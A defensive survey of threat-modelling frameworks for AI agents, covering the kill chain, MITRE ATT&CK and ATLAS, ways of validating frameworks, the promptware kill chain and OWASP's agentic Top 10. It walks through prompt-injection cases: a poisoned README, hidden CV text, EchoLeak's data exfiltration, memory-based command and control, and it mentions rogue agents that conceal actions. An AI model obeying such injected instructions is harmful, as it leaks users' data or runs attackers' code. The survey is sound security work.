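# Threat modelling frameworks for agentic AI systems: how attack matrices are structured and how far they can be validated

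## Agents, attack stages and what validation means

Threat modelling means working out in advance who or what could harm a system, how, and with what effect. Security teams have long done this for ordinary computer networks and have developed several formats for recording the results. A kill chain lists the stages of an attack in order. An attack matrix is a table in which each column is a goal the attacker has at some point in an attack, and the cells under it are techniques for achieving that goal. The best-known matrix is MITRE ATT&CK, which covers attacks on company networks. Its counterpart for AI systems is MITRE ATLAS. People now apply both formats to AI agents, which differ from older software in ways that affect how an attack unfolds.

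### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps and with stored memory. Official definitions are similar. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists the parts as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

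*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes how the parts work together in a loop. The model receives a context containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. It produces a structured request to use a tool, for example to read a file, send an email or transfer funds. Ordinary software executes that request and adds the result to the context, and the model then proposes the next action. Each action depends on the context at that point rather than on a sequence fixed in advance, and the context includes documents and tool outputs that neither the user nor the developer wrote. An agent may also hand parts of its task to other agents, which may hand them on again.

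An agent's tools run with permissions that somebody has delegated to it, such as access to a mailbox or a company database. A chatbot's mistake produces only bad text, but in an agent, as *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out, the model's decisions directly exercise that delegated authority.

In an example from *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant can browse the web and run commands on the user's machine. It picks a project from a list, downloads it and reads the README file, where an attacker has added an instruction for the AI to download and run a program. If the assistant treats that instruction as part of its task, it runs the attacker's program. The attack works without an unusual request from the user or prior access to the user's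 computer.

### Prompt injection

The README line is an example of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a model's input so that it follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. Someone can type the instructions into the system (direct prompt injection) or put them in content that the agent retrieves, such as a web page, an email or a file (indirect prompt injection).

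In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. He compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model can't separate the two in this way, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in white text telling the model to approve the application, the model may approve it. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to give priority to real instructions,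 or by marking off the untrusted parts of the input, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove the problem entirely. He advises limiting what the agent can do, and assuming that an attacker who gets text into the model's input could use any tool the model can use.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and showed that it worked on real products. Microsoft Edge's chat sidebar could read the page the user was viewing, and invisible instructions on the page steered the chatbot's behaviour. The paper also described attackers emailing instructions to an assistant that processes mail, tricking a user into pasting them, or planting a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

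An agent can't ignore everything it retrieves, since it often needs that content to do its job. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines prompt injection as an attacker's text that tries to redirect the agent without having the authority to give it instructions. One of the applications tested in the paper is an agent that manages server clusters. It has to read event messages to diagnose a fault, but must not take anything in those messages as permission to change who has access.

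Retrieved documents are one route for attacking an agent, and *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) adds two more, memory and tools. An attacker's text can sit in memory until a later task retrieves it, and an outside supplier can replace a harmless tool description with a malicious one after the user has approved it. Because memory lasts, an attacker can plant text one day and cause damage much later, in a different conversation. Security researchers had a format for describing attacks that unfold over time well before agents existed.

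### The kill chain

The format came from the military. US targeting doctrine describes a "kill chain" with the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, turned the idea around so that the defender could study the attacker's steps. All three worked at Lockheed Martin, and their concern was the "advanced persistent threat", meaning well-funded groups that spend years breaking into government and company networks. Their chain has seven stages:

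1. Reconnaissance: the attackers research and choose targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: they combine remote-access malware with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), often inside a PDF or Office file.
3. Delivery: they get the file to the target by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: their code runs, thanks to a software flaw or a user's mistake.
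5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor so that the attackers can stay.
6. Command and control: the infected machine connects to the attackers' server and gives them hands-on access.
7. Actions on objectives: the attackers do what they came to do, which is usually to copy data out.

Hutchins and colleagues hold that an attacker must complete every stage in sequence before reaching the objective, so a defender who blocks any one stage stops the attack. They also argue that an analyst who detects an intrusion at a late stage can assume that the earlier stages succeeded, and should reconstruct them. Because attackers reuse tools, what the analyst learns about the delivery stage of one attempt may stop the next, even if that attempt contains a new exploit.

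Both inferences fail if attacks can skip stages, and the CV example suggests that attacks on language models can. The candidate hides a line of text, the model reads it and the application goes through, without anyone installing a backdoor or opening a command channel. This doesn't refute Hutchins and colleagues, who were writing about hands-on espionage inside networks, but anyone who proposes a stage order for agents has to check it against attacks on agents rather than borrow theirs.

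### ATT&CK and its vocabulary

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began ATT&CK in 2013 for an internal project. One team imitated known attackers inside a monitored part of MITRE's own network, another team tried to detect them, and both needed a shared list of what attackers do. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK: Design and Philosophy*, which MITRE revised in 2020, give the history and the rules. Their vocabulary has since become standard:

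- A tactic is the attacker's goal at one point of an attack, the "why". Credential access (getting hold of passwords and keys) is a tactic.
- A technique is a general way of achieving a tactic, the "how". Dumping credentials from the operating system is a technique for credential access.
- A sub-technique is a narrower version, such as dumping them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins.
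- A procedure is the specific way a technique was carried out in one attack, for instance a named group using the PowerShell scripting tool to get into that process and copy its memory.

A single procedure can involve several techniques at once, and the same technique can appear in several columns. For example, injecting code into a running program can both hide an attacker and give them extra permissions.

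A kill chain has ordered phases, whereas MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK's tactics as unordered and adds that a single intrusion may not include all of them. An attack that skips phases therefore contradicts a kill chain but is consistent with a matrix. A matrix is wrong only if a technique doesn't serve the goal at the head of its column, or if a real attack has no cell to go in. This makes a matrix much easier to extend than a kill chain, and harder to refute. Defenders also can't draw the two inferences above from a matrix, because blocking one column doesn't guarantee that the attack stops, and a technique in one column doesn't prove that anything happened in another. In practice, people still tend to read the columns from left to right as a story, and Strom and colleagues themselves write that ATT&CK reflects the phases of an attack lifecycle.

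The matrix's columns reflect MITRE's editorial judgment, and MITRE has changed them repeatedly. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE at first treated collecting data as part of the tactic for getting data out, but later separated them because it decided they were distinct actions that defenders could detect in different places. Destructive attacks had no column of their own until 2019. MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026) announced that the tactic Defense Evasion had become two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. By October the matrix for company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026), and the new entries included techniques that target or use AI. Part of that growth comes from attackers' behaviour and the rest from MITRE's choices about how to categorise it.

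### The evidence behind an entry

ATT&CK's reputation rests largely on the rule that entries should describe what attackers have done rather than what they could do in theory. Strom and colleagues call this rule "empirical use". Most of the material comes from public reports on known groups, and MITRE must cite a source for every technique it attributes to a group.

Strom and colleagues accept four kinds of evidence for a technique, which makes the rule looser than its reputation. The behaviour may appear in public reports of real attacks. It may appear only in non-public reports, provided that the technique itself is publicly known. Attackers may probably use it without anyone reporting it, in which case the editors judge how credible the source is. Finally, there may be no report of real use, as with some methods published by red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission).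 The editors then weigh how useful the method would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it. MITRE defends this on the grounds that published methods often turn up in real attacks soon afterwards, which seems reasonable. Still, a technique's inclusion in the matrix does not by itself prove that anyone has suffered the attack.

Strom and colleagues also considered fields where nobody has collected reports of attacks or no attackers are active yet, such as building control systems. They expect a model built by their method for such a field to contain "significant amounts of theoretical or red team-derived behaviors", and they would not call it ATT&CK. The same concern applies to AI agents and is one reason ATLAS labels its techniques by the evidence behind them.

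### Five meanings of validation

People who say that a framework is "validated" may have any of five questions in mind:

1. Do the entries describe real attacks?
2. Is anything missing?
3. Do the stages occur in the stated order?
4. Do two analysts file the same attack in the same place?
5. Does using the framework improve security?

A matrix can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. It could cite a real incident in every cell and still omit half of what attackers do, or it could cover everything they do in categories so vague that no two analysts would apply them the same way.

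Incident reports and tests both provide evidence about whether entries in an attack matrix describe real threats, but a successful test shows only that a technique works on the system tested, not that criminals use it. Testers also need to check that the attack really succeeded. Zhou and colleagues look for leaked private data in outgoing messages and application records, because an agent's statement that it has disclosed the data doesn't prove that it did.

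Completeness is harder, because nobody has a list of all attacks to compare with. By Strom and colleagues' account, organisations never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. A collection of incidents can therefore expose a gap in a framework but can't show that there are no gaps. What people usually measure instead is coverage, the share of the items on a reference list that a framework, benchmark or product addresses:

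coverage = items addressed ÷ items on the reference list

Zhou and colleagues ran four automated red-teaming services against 46 attack scenarios in 10 agent applications. At least one service succeeded in 18 scenarios, so their joint coverage was 39%, higher than the success rate of any single service (21.0% to 25.4%). The scenarios concentrate on confidentiality and unauthorised actions, so the 39% should not be read as a share of all the attacks that agents face.

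The share of listed techniques that a security product covers depends on what counts as covering a technique and on how finely the list divides its techniques. Strom and colleagues give the example of the Windows command *ipconfig*, which displays a computer's network settings. Attackers run it to find out where they are on a network, but administrators also run it routinely for legitimate reasons. A product might record every use without raising an alarm, and it is unclear whether that counts as coverage. A product that watches only for *ipconfig* will also miss an attacker who gets the same information through PowerShell. Strom and colleagues regard full coverage of ATT&CK as unrealistic and warn against using the framework as a checklist.

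Attacks with reliable timelines are the natural evidence for the order of stages, but only stages that someone observed independently should count. If investigators follow the kill chain's advice and assume that the earlier stages took place, their reports will tend to show all the stages in the expected order whatever really happened.

Agreement between analysts depends on both the categories and the people applying them. Analysts who apply ATT&CK's rules in good faith can still disagree. Malware that contacts its server by ordinary web traffic over an unusual port belongs under two techniques, one for the web traffic and one for the port, but an analyst may record only one. An attacker may delete files to hide traces or to destroy data, and the analyst has to decide which the attacker intended.

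The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa. Suppose two analysts each judge whether a given technique occurred in 100 incidents:

| | Analyst B: yes | Analyst B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Analyst A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.80. But some of that would happen by luck. Each analyst says yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time, so if they answered at random at those rates they would both say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of cases and both say no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the analysts achieved:

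kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most for rare techniques. If the same analysts had both said yes to only 2 incidents and no to 78, with the same 20 disagreements, observed agreement would still be 0.80 but kappa would drop to about 0.05. Kappa measures only consistency, so two analysts who share a misunderstanding can still score high.

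Most users of a framework want improved security, which is the hardest of the five to demonstrate. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate their case with three intrusion attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered an unknown exploit. In March the attackers changed their delivery method but reused the exploit. By June the defenders had protections at every stage from weaponization to command and control. They had at least one protection in place each time, and the account plausibly shows a team learning from its opponent. But it has no comparison group, and a capable team without a kill chain might have learned the same things. MITRE's original project used a more systematic measure, based on how well its defenders detected documented attacker behaviour. A team can get steadily better at that while real attackers move to something undocumented.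 More convincing evidence would come from comparing similar teams with and without a framework and counting the attacks that got through.

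## How a stage-based matrix for AI agents is built

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, so both use the same vocabulary of tactics, techniques and procedures. ATLAS covers more than agents, and many entries describe attacks on older systems, such as programs that classify files as malware. Most of the agent material dates from autumn 2025 onwards, and MITRE fitted much of it into existing columns.

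### The columns of ATLAS

MITRE publishes the matrix as a data file that anyone can download. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics in this order:

| | Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gather information about the AI system | Jan 2022 |
| 2 | Resource Development | Obtain accounts, infrastructure or other means of attack | Jan 2022 |
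| 3 | Initial Access | Get into the AI system | Jan 2022 |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Reach the model itself, directly or through a product | May 2021 |
| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code | Jan 2022 |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep a foothold | Jan 2022 |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | Oct 2023 |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Jan 2022 |
| 9 | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Oct 2023 |
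| 10 | Discovery | Learn about the environment from inside | Jan 2022 |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems | Oct 2025 |
| 12 | Collection | Gather material worth stealing | Jan 2022 |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack on the model | May 2021 |
| 14 | Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems and direct them | Apr 2024 |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Get the stolen material out | Jan 2022 |
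| 16 | Impact | Disrupt, manipulate or destroy systems and data | Jan 2022 |

Fourteen of these tactics refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no counterpart there because they describe steps that arise only when the target is a model. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives an example from 2020, when Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. The team queried the model, a form of AI Model Access, until they could build a working copy. Building the copy and looking for inputs it got wrong were AI Attack Staging. The team then used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have turned down.

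The position numbers in the file set the matrix's layout from left to right, but they don't set the order in which attackers act. AI Attack Staging is thirteenth, although MITRE notes that attackers can do some of that work offline, which may well mean before they approach the target. As with ATT&CK, the wording still suggests a sequence, since the description of Reconnaissance mentions "other phases of the adversary lifecycle".

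Some inherited columns fit agents awkwardly. MITRE files prompt injection under Execution, which it defines as running malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software. A sentence hidden in a README isn't code in the usual sense, though an agent that obeys it may do as much damage as a program would. The technique AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the attacker gets an agent to use its tools, appears under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. That makes sense, since one hijacked tool call can carry out an action, use permissions the attacker lacks and reach another system. But if a report names only the technique, readers can't tell which of the three goals the attacker had.

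Changes to ATT&CK, the parent matrix, don't automatically carry over to ATLAS either. The July ATLAS file still has the single Defense Evasion column that ATT&CK had already split. A team that uses both matrices now has to reconcile the two.

### What an entry contains

A typical technique is Search Open Technical Databases, in which an attacker reads a company's publications to find out what AI it uses. Its entry has an identifier (AML.T0000), a description of a few paragraphs, creation and last-modified dates, a link to the equivalent ATT&CK technique, a platform and a maturity label. The platform is the kind of system the technique applies to, which can be predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or an ordinary company network. Three sub-techniques cover journals, preprint archives and company blogs.

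Separate records in the file connect the entries. One type links a technique to each tactic it serves, and another links a sub-technique to its parent. MITRE only has to edit a link to move a technique to a different column or add it to a second one.

MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the guide to the file, describes mitigations and case studies as separate objects. A mitigation describes a defence and the techniques it counters. A case study breaks one attack into procedure steps and assigns each step to a technique. The technique pages on the website display those steps as examples, a feature introduced in MITRE's *October 2021* (2021). Readers can therefore look up how a technique in the matrix has been used, or which techniques an attack involved.

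CyberDefenders describes all the case studies as real attacks, but its opening example is the exercise that Microsoft ran against itself.

The technique entries have no field for how likely a technique is to work, how much harm it does or what the attacker must have achieved beforehand. The case studies give the order of steps, each for a single attack. The matrix can list both memory poisoning and remote control, but it can't express a rule that one requires the other.

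### How an attack gets into the matrix

People outside MITRE can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. The website checks each uploaded case study against a schema, a formal description of the fields a file must contain. This check can detect missing fields but not false claims, so MITRE's staff still have to judge the evidence.

Companies also contribute through a MITRE research project called Secure AI, which began in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for contributing, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Siemens and Verizon Business. They say the project helped develop, update and expand the matrix by more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Large banks and security firms are well placed to notice attacks, but they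 aren't a representative sample of the organisations that run agents. The matrix will tend to be most complete in the areas its contributors have examined.

Much of the agent material in ATLAS started at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Its researchers study how people can misconfigure, manipulate and exploit agents, and present their findings at conferences such as Black Hat. They combined these findings with other published work in their own open-source table, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. MITRE and Zenity then adapted part of that table for ATLAS, adding 14 techniques and sub-techniques in version 5.0.0.

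One of these is AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the context that an agent's model works from to cause a lasting change in the agent's behaviour. Zenity describes two narrower versions. In the memory version, the attacker alters what the model remembers, which affects future conversations. In the thread version, the malicious instructions stay in one conversation and affect the rest of it, possibly over several sessions. In ATLAS the parent technique became AML.T0080, with Memory and Thread as sub-techniques. MITRE placed all three under Persistence, treating the poisoning as a way to keep a foothold. An analyst could equally have treated it as a way to make the agent do something and placed it next to prompt injection under Execution.

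The rest of the 14 entries describe what an attacker can do once an agent is within reach: change its configuration, identify its tools and data sources, extract passwords from documents it can search, and send data out through its tools. In the July 2026 file they occupy six columns, none of which is Initial Access, Lateral Movement, Command and Control or Impact.

Zenity's later contributions filled some of that space. According to Zenity, the first ATLAS update of 2026 added techniques including AI Agent Clickbait, which lures a browsing agent into clicking or copying something harmful, and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. MITRE files these under Execution and Impact.

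A third technique from that update, AI Service API, was instead inspired by a case study of a particular piece of malware, SesameOp. Its operators used OpenAI's Assistants API as a hidden channel for sending commands and receiving replies. Zenity contributed to the case study, and MITRE filed the resulting technique under Command and Control. The technique fits that tactic only loosely, because MITRE defines the tactic as communicating with compromised AI systems, and a backdoor that passes its messages through an AI service doesn't need the victim to have an AI system at all. The attacker is using AI to hide ordinary command-and-control traffic rather than attacking an agent.

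### Maturity labels

Version 5.0.0 also introduced the maturity field, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. It has three values:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

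ATT&CK's editors weigh similar evidence when they decide whether to admit a technique. ATLAS has the advantage of showing its judgement on every entry, and Cunningham and Dotter report that users can now filter the matrix by it. A team that wants to prepare only for attacks that have already happened can hide everything else.

The labels measure the evidence for a technique, not how dangerous it is. MITRE rates reading a target's journal articles as only feasible, although it is easy to do. It rates Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which includes downloading public models and datasets, as realized. Neither label helps much in deciding what to defend against first. A single incident is enough for the top level, so that label also doesn't show how common a technique is.

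A sub-technique can have a different label from its parent. For example, the datasets sub-technique of Acquire Public AI Artifacts is labelled only "demonstrated". Anyone reporting the share of ATLAS that is "realized" should therefore say whether the figure includes sub-techniques.

A further problem for agents is that each entry has only one label, however many platforms it covers. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, for example, applies to predictive, generative and agentic AI. An incident involving a malware classifier could earn the "realized" label for all three, and a reader who filters for agentic techniques would then see "realized" even if no attack on an agent had occurred. Readers can check this in the entry's case studies.

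### Growth and versions

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE developed with Microsoft. The website opened in 2021, and MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) gives the first counts under the ATLAS name. The later counts come from MITRE's notes for version 5.0.0, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* for version 5.1.0, and CyberDefenders for the May 2026 release.

| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
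|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0 | Sept 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | Nov 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |

From September 2025 to May 2026, the number of techniques rose by about half and the number of case studies by nearly three quarters. Eighteen techniques appeared between versions 5.0.0 and 5.1.0 alone, while MITRE and its partners were working through a backlog of published research on agents, so this growth does not measure how fast attackers are inventing new attacks.

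Sources also don't always count the same thing. In August 2026, EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, reported 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. CyberDefenders gives a total of about 170 techniques including sub-techniques. Comparing EC-Council's 170 with the 84 techniques of version 5.1.0 would make the matrix appear to have doubled in under a year.

Releases have become more frequent. Version 5.4.0 came out in February 2026 and added techniques including Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host. ThreatConnect's *CAL Release Notes* refer to a version 5.5.0, after which MITRE began to number releases by year and month. Cunningham and Dotter announced in May that ATLAS had moved to a monthly schedule. But a monthly release needn't contain new techniques. The matrix in the July file has a last-modified date of 27 May, and EC-Council's August figures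 match those for May.

The number of tactics is 16 at both ends of the table, but MITRE didn't leave them alone in between. At launch it simply imported 14 tactics from ATT&CK and added its two AI-specific ones. The creation dates in the current file suggest that in January 2022 it replaced the imported tactics with ten rewritten for AI and dropped the other four. All four have since come back: Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. (Vectra AI names Command and Control as the tactic that version 5.1.0 added, but by MITRE's dates it was Lateral Movement.)

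The July 2026 ATLAS matrix has at least four techniques under Command and Control and at least three under Lateral Movement. A draft by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says ATLAS lacks both columns. That would have been true of both in 2023 and of one of them in the summer of 2025. In its description of Lateral Movement, MITRE singles out agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

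### The promptware kill chain

ATLAS covers every type of AI system and gives the order of events only in its case studies. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) covers only attacks that work by feeding text, images or audio to a language model, and it arranges the stages in a chain with some explicit dependencies.

"Promptware" is malware that starts from a prompt. Proponents of the term argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all for attacks that differ greatly in how long they last and how far they spread, and that defenders who think only about the injection neglect what happens afterwards. Conventional exploits don't count as promptware, even when they target an AI application and do the same damage, because they don't go through the model.

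| | Stage | What happens | Can an attack do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial Access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's context through prompt injection | No |
| 2 | Privilege Escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse | Yes, if the model would do it anyway |
| 3 | Reconnaissance | The injected prompt gets the model to reveal which files, tools and other agents it can reach | Yes, if the attacker already knows the target |
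| 4 | Persistence | The instructions survive in memory or in stored documents | Yes, unless the attack needs stage 5 |
| 5 | Command and Control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Yes |
| 6 | Lateral Movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | Yes |
| 7 | Actions on Objective | The attacker steals data, spends money, runs code or does other harm | No, since this is the attacker's purpose |

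On an ordinary computer, privilege escalation means getting permissions that an account doesn't have. Brodt and colleagues use the term for getting a model to do something that it can do but would otherwise refuse because of its training or the developer's instructions. If an agent already sends email as part of its normal work, an attacker who only wants it to send another can skip this stage, because no jailbreak is needed.

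Reconnaissance comes third, whereas Hutchins and colleagues put it first. The attackers they described studied a chosen organisation before sending anything. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may not know which application will read them or what that application can do. The injected prompt then has to make the model examine its own context, which can happen only once the prompt is in, and the next step can depend on what the model finds. An attacker aiming at a known product can work out the steps in advance and write them into the prompt, in which case the research still happens, but before the chain begins.

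Persistence comes in two forms. Instructions in an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation stay inactive until the application retrieves that item, so the attacker can't be sure when or whether they will take effect. Instructions in the application's long-term memory are more dependable, because the application loads them into every later conversation. Most of the remaining stages don't need persistence, since an agent can read a poisoned page and leak a file within one task.

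Brodt and colleagues set two conditions for command and control, the stage in which an attacker sends new instructions to a compromised application. The attacker needs a lasting foothold in order to have something to direct, and the application must fetch untrusted content from the internet so that new instructions can reach it. An October 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT met both conditions. The attack stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the attacker could change the instructions by editing that page.

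The definitions determine how strict this dependency is. In another demonstration from the same month, a web page got Anthropic's Claude, which was operating a computer, to run ordinary malware that then connected to the attacker's server. Brodt and colleagues record neither persistence nor command and control for this attack. They treat the malware as the final action, and note that running code on a machine can start a new, conventional kill chain. Their rule therefore covers controlling the model through prompts, but not every way of remotely controlling the machine.

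Brodt and colleagues define persistence both as surviving beyond a single inference (one run of the model) and as lasting across sessions. These are nearly equivalent for a simple chatbot, but a long-running agent may run its model hundreds of times within one task while carrying its context along. An injected instruction can therefore outlast a single inference without anyone poisoning a memory or a document, and an attacker might then be able to send new instructions for as long as the task continues. Such an attack meets the first part of the definition, but not the second if it ends with the session.

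The promptware chain supports fewer inferences than the one Hutchins and colleagues proposed. They held that blocking any stage stops the attack. In the promptware chain, preventing all writes to memory doesn't stop an agent from leaking a file on its first visit to a malicious page. An investigator who finds command and control can infer that the attack achieved persistence, but not that it involved a jailbreak or reconnaissance.

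Brodt and colleagues write that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This is reasonable, but if stages can occur in almost any combination, hardly any attack could count as evidence against the order. The main claim that evidence could contradict is the link between persistence and command and control, and that link is partly true by definition. Brodt and colleagues also coded thirty-six incidents and studies against their stages, but this is better evidence of how often each stage appears than of whether the sequence is right.

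The chain and ATLAS use many of the same names for different things. The chain puts prompt injection under Initial Access, while ATLAS puts it under Execution, although Vectra AI's guide to ATLAS also lists it under Initial Access. The chain's Reconnaissance stage is closer to Discovery in ATLAS, which covers techniques for finding out which tools an agent has. Evasion has its own column in ATLAS, but Brodt and colleagues spread it across the other stages of the chain. Anyone who combines figures from the two has to match up their categories first.

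### Documented and anticipated attacks

Cisco, which has its own AI security framework, criticises ATLAS for lagging behind new attacks because it records documented ones. The usual description of ATLAS leaves it open to this criticism. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, for example, describes a knowledge base built on observations of real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams. That description would exclude an attack that has worked only in a laboratory.

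The maturity field partly addresses the criticism. MITRE can list a technique as feasible based on academic research, before anyone has used it in a real attack, but someone must still have carried it out and published the result.

The dates suggest that ATLAS has lagged behind published attacks, at least for agents. Brodt and colleagues date an attack that planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory to September 2024, and ATLAS gained its entry for memory poisoning a year later. They date the first self-spreading prompt, an email worm called Morris II, to March 2024, and MITRE created the Lateral Movement column nineteen months later. The second delay is less serious than it looks because ATLAS also has a technique for self-replicating prompts under Persistence. Monthly releases should shorten the wait between publication and entry, but not the time before a researcher publishes.

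A matrix sometimes has a column before anyone has demonstrated an attack on an agent that belongs in it. MITRE created the Command and Control column in April 2024, six months before what Brodt and colleagues regard as the first demonstration of controlling a language model application remotely through prompts. MITRE could add the column early because the goal was already familiar from ordinary networks. Such a column can prompt defenders to ask whether an attacker could direct their agent from outside, but it doesn't explain how.

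The lag matters to people designing a new kind of agent, who can't wait for a case study and have to work out what could go wrong from the agent's parts and permissions. People writing rules to detect current attacks still have good reason to prefer techniques with evidence behind them, since the likely ones would be hard to find in a list of everything imaginable.

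## Lists, layers and attack trees, with one attack filed in each

Three kinds of framework suit designers of new agents better than a table of attack stages. A list gives the risks that experts consider most serious, a layer model sorts threats by the part of the system they affect, and an attack tree works backwards from one harm in one deployment. Filing one attack, EchoLeak, in all three shows what each records and what it leaves out.

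### EchoLeak in outline

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack as follows:

1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the human recipient.
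2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential data.
4. The chat window loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

The attack got past a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links and a browser policy that limits where images may come from. Security researchers call it "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question. Copilot barely counts as an agent here, because it could search company data but couldn't send an email. The attacker therefore relied on the chat window to get the data out.

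Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both published details in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in use, but Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, although both used the same scoring system.

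### The OWASP list

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. In December 2025 it published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced the entries, some of them with an example:

| Code | Risk | What goes wrong | Named example |
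|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended scope, for instance with leaked credentials | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
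| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content changes the agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
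| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own account | Replit |

The list took more than a year of research and review. OWASP (2025) credits over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies with contributing. A review board, which included members from NIST (the US standards agency), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, then evaluated the result. The list draws on a broad range of expert opinion, but OWASP's announcement doesn't describe an incident count or scoring rule that would explain why these ten risks were chosen. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks aren't theoretical, but they name an example for only six of them.

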